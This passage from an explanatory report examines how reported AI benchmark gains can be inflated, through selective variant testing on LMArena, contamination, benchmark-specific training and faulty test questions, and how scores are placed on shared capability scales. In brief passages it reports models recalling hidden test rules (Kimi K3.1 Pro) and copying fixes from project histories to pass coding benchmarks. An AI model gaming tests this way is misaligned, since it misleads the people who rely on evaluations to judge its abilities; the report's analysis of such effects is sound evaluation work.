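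The 50-point figure implies that the measured ratings of the 20 variants have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant received 3,000 votes, the true differences would have a standard deviation of about 26, and only 3 of the 50 points would be noise. Noise alone would produce 50 points only if each variant had about 170 votes. Both sides could therefore be right, because they describe different quantities. Private testing might raise a developer's rating by 50 points while overstating the chosen model's true rating by very little. This calculation does not show whether real variants differ that much.

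In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena without disclosing that they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. This is correct, because each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 17 or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can hide the lower of two such ratings would gain about 6 points (0.56 × 11) on average from noise alone.

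They also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been strong candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference, even though these confidence intervals overlap too. One pair can't show how much variants typically differ, but this gap casts doubt on the assumption that all variants are equal.

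### What happens after release

LMArena's other argument is that the bias disappears as users vote on the released model. New votes are free of the selection effect, but they only dilute the old ones. If a variant won with 3,000 votes and the rating pools all its votes, the remaining overstatement after n new votes is

remaining overstatement = original overstatement × 3,000/(3,000 + n)

An overstatement of 14 points falls to 7 after 3,000 new votes and to 1.4 after 27,000. The rating is most inflated when the launch announcement reports it, and an evaluator who looks it up months later can mostly ignore the effect.

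In its reply, LMArena also set out preliminary plans to change its policy. It would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and it would mark retired models. If a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label the rating "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes.

The label would help, but some overstatement would remain. A developer that tested exactly ten equal variants could gain about 10 points without triggering the label. If LMArena keeps the earlier votes in the rating, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would leave 60% of the overstatement. A rating based only on the new votes would remove the overstatement, but its standard error would be about 8 points.

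Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by publishing the score of every variant and limiting how many each developer could test at once, for example to three. A limit of three would reduce the worst case to about 5 points, and publishing every score would let anyone calculate the correction.

Their complaint about retired models also matters to anyone comparing a new model with an old one. They found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. An older model's rating is then based on votes against opponents that may also have left, which makes it harder to compare with the ratings of current models. The resulting error could make a gain look too large or too small.

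### Llama 4 Maverick: the ranked model and the released one

The formula credits a developer with the real differences between variants on the assumption that the developer releases the variant that scores highest. That assumption was wrong for Llama 4 Maverick, because Meta released a different version from the one that the Arena ranked. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that criticises the leaderboard, says that Meta tuned the ranked version specifically to do well there. In Surge AI's example, a user asked what time it was and received bulleted options with bold text and emojis.

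In the worked example above, the noise in the winner's rating is only 3 points. If the developer released an average variant instead of the winner, the published rating would be 32 points too high for the released product. More votes on the winner would correct only the noise, leaving an error of 29 points.

LMArena says its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models. The Maverick case shows why an evaluator should still compare the exact version name on the leaderboard with the one released to the public. Singh and colleagues warn more generally that there is no guarantee the ranked model is the one developers offer to customers.

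A misleading rating on one benchmark doesn't discredit a developer's other figures: Meta's GPQA-Diamond score for Maverick was compatible with Epoch AI's.

Even when a developer releases the variant that scored best, the part of its lead that is not due to chance may be specific to the Arena. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from 0 to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. Private testing gives developers more of this data because users send prompts to each variant.

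LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result isn't evidence about human votes on the Arena itself. The experiment supports the conclusion that training on Arena prompts can improve performance on similar prompts without an equal improvement elsewhere, but it doesn't show that any developer's Arena rating rose this way.

### Separating selection from scoring

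The winner's curse also affects evaluators who try many prompts with one model and report the best result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a protocol called SIREN for this situation. It keeps the questions that choose a prompt separate from the questions that measure its performance:

1. Search for good prompts or program settings on a small set of training questions. Then freeze the shortlist, so that no new candidates can enter.
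2. Take a separate pool of questions and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on one half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Score the same candidates on the other half and take their weighted average. Luck in the first half can affect the weights but cannot directly inflate these scores.
5. Repeat the split, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.
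6. Use a bootstrap, a method that simulates repeated sampling, to calculate a confidence interval. The evaluator works out how much each question contributed to the final estimate, both through the weights and through the second-half scores. Random multipliers applied to these contributions show how much the estimate would vary with other questions, without a new search.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where every candidate had the same true accuracy of about 59.6% on 500 questions. The simulation can also be used to check the formula for the winner's curse. All candidates answered the same questions, and the part of the chance error that differed between them comes to about 1.9 points.

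| Candidates tried | Overstatement from the formula (points) | Overstatement in the simulation (points) | How often the best score beat that of an equal rival with 3 candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 48.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 62.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 76.4 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 86.3 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 94.0 |

The formula is never off by more than 0.3 points. In the last column, a system that tried 50 candidates almost always beat an equally good system that tried three, so a small overstatement can decide a ranking. SIREN's estimates were always within 0.3 points of the true value, and its confidence intervals never led to a false claim that one system was better.

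The researchers then used real questions from the mathematics and law sections of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They tested eleven open models with two ways of finding prompts, random search and the optimisation software DSPy, at four search budgets. The table shows the average difference in percentage points from a common reference score. "Same data" means choosing and scoring the best candidate on the same questions. "Held-out data" means choosing it on half of the questions, scoring it on the other half and averaging the scores over ten splits.

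| Subject and search method | Best candidate, same data | Best candidate, held-out data | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Judged against this reference, same-data scores were right in 109 of 176 cases about whether the tuned prompts beat the default, and SIREN was right in 167.

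The first column measures more than the winner's curse. Part of the "bias" it shows for the two methods other than SIREN is the real advantage of a better prompt, because the reference is the score of SIREN's own weighted average, and those weights are nearly equal. At the setting used in the experiments, a candidate that scores 10 points higher than another receives only about 11% more weight. SIREN therefore reports roughly the average of the shortlist, while the other two methods report the top-scoring candidate.

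The gap between the first two columns is a better guide to the size of the winner's curse, because both methods pick a single winner. It is between 0.7 and 0.9 points in every row, and even this may be too high, since choosing on half of the questions leads to slightly worse choices. Zhang and colleagues compared each method with fresh-data results for its own way of choosing. The average error was 0.22 points for the same-data score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both methods got the direction of the change right in 165 of 176 cases. On these benchmarks, with over 1,000 questions and at most ten shortlisted candidates, the winner's curse was small and SIREN was no more accurate than the same-data score.

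SIREN's confidence intervals are useful when several candidates are close. In simulations with two candidates, its 95% intervals contained the true value 93.7% to 96.0% of the time. When the evaluator picked a single winner in each split instead of using weights, coverage fell as low as 89.8%, because the intervals did not account for uncertainty about which candidate would win.

The protocol's guarantees also assume a fixed shortlist, so they don't cover how much the result would change if someone repeated the search. The evaluator needs every candidate's result on every question, which developers rarely publish. A user who will deploy one prompt needs that prompt's expected score, and a simple split gives an estimate that is easier to interpret. The evaluator chooses the winner on one set of questions, then tests only that winner on another.

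### When the developer does not disclose N

An outside evaluator usually sees one score and doesn't know how many others the developer discarded. The formula still gives an upper limit on the average overstatement, because the error is largest when all variants are equally good. For up to 100 variants, the limit is 2.5 × s, or about 16 points for an Arena rating based on 3,000 votes. For a test score of 80%, with a correlation of 0.5 between variants, the limit is about 5 percentage points if the test has 198 questions and about 1 if it has 5,000.

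A wrong guess about N matters little, since going from 100 variants to 1,000 raises the limit on the 198-question test only from 5 points to 6.5. This kind of selection could therefore explain most of a reported gain of 3 points on such a test, but not most of a 15-point gain. The limit does not cover cases like Maverick's, where the developer released a different version from the one it had tested.

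Subtracting the full limit from every new model's score would underrate most of them. In the example with ten variants and a true spread of 20 points, noise raised the released model's score by 3 points, but an evaluator who assumed the variants were equally capable would subtract 10 and underrate the model by 7. The older model's score is probably overstated too, so correcting only the new score would understate the gain even more.

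Better information allows a smaller correction. An evaluator can ask the developer how many variants it tested, the average and standard deviation of their scores, and whether it released the winner. If the standard deviation is 21 points and each score has a standard error of 6.3, about 9% of the winner's lead over the average is noise. Moving the winner's score 9% of the way towards the average, a form of shrinkage, removes the expected error.

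If the developer won't say how many attempts it made, an outsider can sometimes count them, as Singh and colleagues did by questioning anonymous models on the Arena. The count will often be incomplete, but even a rough one is useful because m(N) grows slowly with N.

An evaluator who waits for fresh data doesn't need to know N. On the Arena, fresh data means votes cast after release. On a benchmark with fixed questions, it means new questions that played no part in choosing the model. Repeating the test with the same questions isn't enough, because a variant that won because those questions suited it will have the same advantage again. Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA-Diamond therefore couldn't detect this part of the winner's curse.

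## Testing whether the gain carries over to new questions

New questions also expose errors not caused by luck or selection. Even if a developer runs a single version of its model once, in a fair harness, the score can mislead because of contamination, training aimed at the type of task in the test, or faulty questions.

Contamination can make a gain look too large if the new model has memorized more of the test than the old one, or too small if the old model has memorized more. It changes the ranking of models only if some benefit much more than others.

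A developer can also train on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark without using any of the test questions. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, call this "benchmaxxing" to distinguish it from training on leaked questions. The resulting gain is real and would show up on new questions of exactly the same type. But evaluators who mistake it for a gain in general ability rank specialised models above better all-rounders.

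Faulty questions lead graders to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Rejecting correct answers caps scores and shrinks every gain, but usually doesn't change the ranking of models. Scores are inflated when graders accept wrong answers, and the ranking can change if some models give more of those answers than others.

### How to run a fresh-question test

1. Write new questions on the same subjects as the old ones, in the same format and of the same difficulty.
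2. Check the difficulty by giving both sets to people, or to models that cannot have seen either set.
3. Run the older and the newer model on both sets with the same harness.
4. Subtract the gain on the new questions from the gain on the old ones. The result estimates how much the original benchmark overstated the gain.

If the new questions are harder for both models by the same number of points, the extra difficulty cancels in step 4.

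*CoEval* (2026), which presents a method for ranking models on custom tasks, reports a deliberate case of contamination in which Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, was trained to memorise 200 public science questions. Its score on them rose from 62.5% to 100%, above the 84.5% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. On 100 fresh questions it rose from 53% to 74%, below GPT-4o mini's 81%. The gain was 37.5 points on the memorised questions and 21 on the fresh ones, so memorisation accounts for 16.5 points. Dismissing the whole gain because of the leak would have been a larger error (21 points) than accepting all of it (16.5 points).

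With only 100 fresh questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points. GPT-4o mini's 7-point lead on these questions is about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference between the two scores, so the experiment is better evidence of inflation than of which model is stronger.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared scores on original and paraphrased questions. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, even clean base models lost about 21 points because the paraphrases were harder. An evaluator who didn't account for that drop would have concluded that nearly every model had memorised the test.

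The best-known test of models on new questions is GSM1k, from 2024. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, had people write about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. They checked that the two sets had similar human solve rates, numbers of solution steps and sizes of answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Many frontier models, the most capable at the time, showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to drop further, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, so memorisation probably explains only part of the gap.

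### Drops among weaker models

Xiao and Cheng reanalysed the answers of 47 public models to 3,691 questions from four benchmarks. The models included Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, all far behind today's frontier. The models' rankings on the original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 between rankings on the original questions and on newly written ones.

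They also examined models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test set added about 19 points on average, and on GSM8K one of these models fell 17 places when scored on paraphrases. The method can therefore detect a large leak, but it missed models that had memorised the paraphrases themselves. The newly written questions exposed those models.

A leaderboard's order can stay stable even when a single gain is inflated. Xiao and Cheng estimate that 95% of their results had at most 3.5 points of extra inflation. That hardly affects the order of 47 models with very different abilities, but it could account for all of a 3-point gain. The largest estimate was about 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

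Leaks are larger in some newer models. Qin and colleagues tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then reproduced other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model also reproduced the reference answer and any answer options.

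They then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked question as answered incorrectly. The average of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%.

The Anti-Hack score is a very harsh correction because it assumes that a model couldn't have solved any leaked question honestly. Qin and colleagues' figures also allow a milder one, which leaves the leaked questions out. For three of ERNIE's most contaminated benchmarks it gives:

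| Benchmark | Leaked questions (%) | Original score (%) | Anti-Hack score (%) | Score on remaining questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the remaining questions as on the whole test, so its fall to last place may come from the correction. However, the model may also have memorised questions that it did not happen to reproduce, and only six HumanEval questions remain. Testing it on new questions would settle whether memorisation raised its score.

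### Drops among frontier models

The clearest drops among stronger models come from MaxxBench. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo created it by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updating the tests to match. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison between the original and altered tasks with two leading open models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

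These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points may reflect memorization, narrow training or harder tasks. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek changes much less, from 8.0 points to 5.5, and chance could easily produce that change with 89 tasks. An evaluator who tested only Kimi on the altered tasks would have concluded that it was no better than DeepSeek, or even worse.

Kimi also shows signs of having seen hidden tests. When asked to list its instructions for a task that involved harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, the model included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though they appear nowhere in the task. While solving 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules of this kind in 9, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, and they don't show how many tasks Kimi would have failed without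 the recalled rules. But if the leak helped the new model more than the old one, it inflated the reported gain.

For closed models, there is more evidence that they have memorised benchmark material than of how this affects their scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had each memorised some of the fixes that SWE-bench Verified asks for. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes another test, in which a model guesses a hidden answer option. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. This suggests that they had memorised some of the older questions, although the same gap would appear if the older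 questions' options were easier to predict.

Large gains can also appear on a new test. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, models have to rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, while Epoch AI estimates that the leading models from a year earlier would have solved about 30%. Although the benchmark is new, it uses existing programs whose code is public. Epoch AI's initial checks suggested that memorisation was not the main reason for the results, but could not rule out that it contributed. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that a test can be contaminated even if it was published recently.

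### Comparing two benchmarks instead of writing new questions

New questions are expensive, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, look for contamination in existing scores. They compare AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, with MATH-500, an older mathematics benchmark. Only models released on or after 6 February 2025 could have trained on the AIME 2025 problems. All the models came out after MATH-500, so any of them might have trained on it.

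If contamination raised the later models' AIME scores, they should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Zhang and colleagues assume that both scores follow an S-shaped curve as computing power grows. A logit transformation, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), makes the relationship between the two scores roughly linear, which gives

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × D + error

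D is 1 for models released after the cut-off date and 0 for the others, so γ measures the shift. For example, if γ were 0.3, a later model with a predicted score of 80% would on average score about 84%.

Using 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, Zhang and colleagues found a positive shift with a p-value of 0.15. If there were no real shift, chance alone would produce one at least this large about 15% of the time. The result is compatible with no inflation, but they say it does not rule out modest contamination.

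The test also has limits. If newer training methods help more with hard competition problems than with MATH-500, γ will be positive even without a leak. If later models have also memorised more of MATH-500, the shift will look too small. And because γ is an average over many models, it can't show whether a leak raised the score of the model in a particular announcement.

### Do coding gains carry over to other coding tasks?

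A developer that trains a model for one type of task can pass every check for leaked questions, so an evaluator has to test the model on other types too. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested seven small open models this way in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026). Other teams had trained these models further on examples of agents fixing software bugs, mainly to raise the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

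Three of the new tests used Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a method (a unit of code) from its description, complete a half-written method, and find and repair a damaged one. Each test had 359 tasks. The fourth was LiveCodeBench, with 341 self-contained programming problems. The table gives the change in percentage points from the original model:

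| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
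| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

The seven models were also scored on four tests of other tasks. Of the 28 scores, 18 fell and 10 rose, and no model improved on all four tests. The paper reports that five models got worse on most of the tests, but its table shows that only four did, while another two got worse on two tests and better on two.

Most of the small changes could be chance, because the difference between two scores on 359 tasks can have a standard error of nearly 4 points before pairing the results by task. It is much harder for chance to explain why no score rose by anything close to the 13 to 33 points gained on SWE-bench Verified. Six of the seven models did get slightly better at writing methods, so some skill may have carried over.

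The largest losses may partly reflect the test format. SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B sometimes failed to follow instructions. The extra training had prepared the models for multi-step work, but Shibaev and colleagues gave every model a single attempt without an agent harness. These tests might underrate what the models can do in the setting they were built for.

The study did not include frontier models. Shibaev and colleagues accept that new foundation models usually improve on a broad range of benchmarks, which is stronger evidence of a general gain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. An evaluator should therefore be much more suspicious of a small model tuned for one benchmark than of a new frontier model that gains on twenty.

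### When the questions are wrong

Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's questions reject correct answers and that a model therefore fails all of them. If it scores 81% on the whole benchmark, it has solved 81 of every 90 sound questions, or 90%. In general,

score on sound questions = reported score/(1 − share of faulty questions)

An older model that scored 72% solved 80% of the sound questions, and a newer one that scored 81% solved 90% of them, so a real gain of 10 points appears as 9. The distortion grows as scores approach the maximum. If a later model scores 88.2%, the failure rate appears to fall from 19% to 11.8%, but on the sound questions it falls from 10% to 2%, a much larger proportional improvement.

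The same faults can also make a model look better than it is. If a successor to the 81% model had memorized the expected answers to half of the faulty questions, it would score 86% without solving any more of the sound ones. A score above 90% on this benchmark would be a warning sign, because a model can get there only by giving answers that are wrongly marked as correct.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, partly to remove impossible tasks from the original SWE-bench. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, citing increasing contamination (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). It had also audited 138 tasks and found that at least 59.4% were flawed, some because their tests rejected working solutions. OpenAI had chosen these tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. Faulty tests cause failures, so a sample chosen this way will contain an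 unusually high share of flawed tasks. The Decoder mistakenly reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark.

The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share is higher if any of the other 362 tasks are flawed. A model that fails all 82 can score at most 83.6%. According to the website Useful Machines, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With a ceiling of 83.6%, that would be a rise from about 90% to 97% of the sound tasks, so progress may have looked slow because few solvable tasks were left. But if models passed some of the flawed tasks by remembering the original fixes, part of the 6-point rise was not progress.

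OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. When SWE-bench Pro was released, leading models solved only about 23% of its tasks, while similar models solved over 70% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that general AI is impossible, see this gap as evidence against benchmark scores, but acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro was also designed to be harder.

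OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* gives that figure for the 731 public tasks. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names in the original code.

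The two audits may differ because a broken task isn't always unsolvable. The choice between them matters because a model that scores 60% has solved 71% of the sound tasks if 15% of all tasks are faulty, but 86% if 30% are. Models can also score too high by memorizing or copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

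Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version. Some errors were probably less serious, but the old scores, including o3's, may understate what models could do. An evaluator should not compare an old model's score on the old version with a new model's score on the corrected one, because the corrections alone could make the new score higher.

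Auditors who check only the tasks that models failed will find correct answers that a test rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for wrongly accepted answers in SWE-bench Verified by generating incorrect fixes that passed the existing tests, then writing stricter tests to catch them. The stricter tests covered 251 of the 500 tasks and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that AI agents had submitted. The top five agents lost 14.6 points on average, and the leader fell to fifth place. New tests can contain errors of their own, so some of the rejected fixes may have been correct.

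Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its leak checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. To correct a reported gain, an evaluator would need that second score for both the old and the new model. The auditors would have to check a random sample of passes as well as failures, because removing only tasks that models failed raises scores even when the models have not improved.

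## Putting scores from different benchmarks on one scale

Even when both scores are accurate, a gain of 5 points means more near the top of a benchmark than in the middle. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the failures, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), captures this difference:

50% to 55%: ln(0.55/0.45) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.20

90% to 95%: ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.90/0.10) = 0.75

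On this logistic scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%. It is also harder to explain by chance. On a test with 198 questions and independent errors, the rise from 90% to 95% is 1.9 standard errors, compared with 1.0 for the rise from 50% to 55%.

A few faulty questions can make logit gains misleading when scores are near 100%. If correct answers to 3% of the questions are always marked wrong, the rise from 90% to 95% is 1.31 logits on the sound questions instead of 0.75, while the rise from 50% to 55% hardly changes. If 5% are faulty, a model that scores 95% has solved every sound question, and its logit on those questions is infinite.

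The logit also doesn't make scores from different benchmarks comparable, because a one-unit gain on an easy benchmark may take more or less improvement in capability than the same gain on a hard one.

### Linking benchmarks through the models they share

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that evaluators can compare models that never took the same test. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the work. Their equation is

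score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope. It is high when the tasks are about equally hard, so that scores shoot up once models reach that level, and low when the benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which reverses the logit and keeps every score between 0 and 100%.

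Models that take several benchmarks link those benchmarks' scales. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1. Model X takes only the easy one and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model Y takes both. Its 88% on the easy one puts it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 50% on the hard one puts it level with that benchmark's difficulty. Model Z takes only the hard one and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Y is therefore 1 unit above X, and Z is 1 unit above Y, so Z is 2 units above X although X and Z have no benchmark in common.

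In practice the slopes are unknown too, so each pair of benchmarks must share several models or be linked through other benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with three or fewer scores. Even so, the scores cover only 19% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones.

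Scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Choosing a different benchmark as the anchor made little difference.

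With these two values, anyone can work out a prediction for WinoGrande by hand. The paper puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65:

GPT-4: 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)) = 83%

GPT-5: 1/(1 + e^(−2.65)) = 93%

A capability gap of 1.05 units adds only 10 points on WinoGrande because the benchmark is nearly saturated. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.1, the same gap would raise the score from 38% to 63%.

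### How well the scale predicts

R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain, averages 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. In cross-validation, where the equation predicts scores that were not used to fit it, the mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The scale is therefore much better at ranking models over a wide range than at predicting a particular score.

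METR's time horizons provide a more independent check, because they were not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models in METR's data, then tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. Only 18 single benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA-Diamond reached 0.75 and FrontierMath 0.97, though FrontierMath's figure comes from about ten models. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than simply guessing the average every time. The fitted line is

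time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives about three hours for GPT-5, and each additional 0.19 units of capability doubles the time horizon.

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate the time horizon doubles about every four months, although the figure in the paper's main text is five. The rate doesn't depend on any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the analysis 100 times, the median rate was 0.54.

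Ho and colleagues also tested the trend on past data. Extending it from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just then. They deliberately chose that date as a worst case. Including the sparse data from before 2023 in the trend would have made the underestimate larger.

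On this scale, many people also seem to have underrated GPT-5. In the version with the older data, GPT-4 is about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 is about 1.0 above GPT-4, yet many people found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that intermediate releases such as GPT-4o and o3 had delivered much of the improvement before GPT-5 appeared. But they add that the estimates for older models are unreliable, so GPT-3 could be badly placed.

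### The Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026

Epoch AI uses the same equation for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates with new scores. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points. An ECI value has no meaning on its own, and the scale has no maximum.

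According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, each with at least four scores. Before fitting the equation, Epoch AI rescales scores so that the score a model would get by guessing counts as zero and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, the highest possible score counts as 100%. For the first three tiers of the old FrontierMath, it uses an error rate of 43%, so GPT-5's 29% counts as 51%.

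For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across reasoning settings and hosting companies. This avoids marking a model down for a bad host, but it introduces some upward bias (the winner's curse), especially for models that testers have run under many settings.

Epoch AI lists these values for leading models in a table from the start of September 2026, just before the release of GPT-6 Astra:

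| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

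Since September 2024 the highest value has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The paper's estimate of 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points, close to the 14 above. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the pace rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that every update fits all the scores together, so new data can change a model's value even if nobody has tested that model again. In Epoch AI's earlier edition, which had 39 benchmarks, o3 had a value of 144.3 at its high setting, compared with 147.1 now. Claude Opus 4.1 has risen from 140.6 to 144.4 and GPT-4 from 125.7 to 126.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro has fallen from 146.2 to 145.8. Part of the change comes from the method, because the earlier edition gave each reasoning setting its own value.

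### Turning an index gain into months of progress

A gain in index points becomes easier to interpret when an evaluator divides it by the normal rate of progress:

months of progress = 12 × gain in points/points per year

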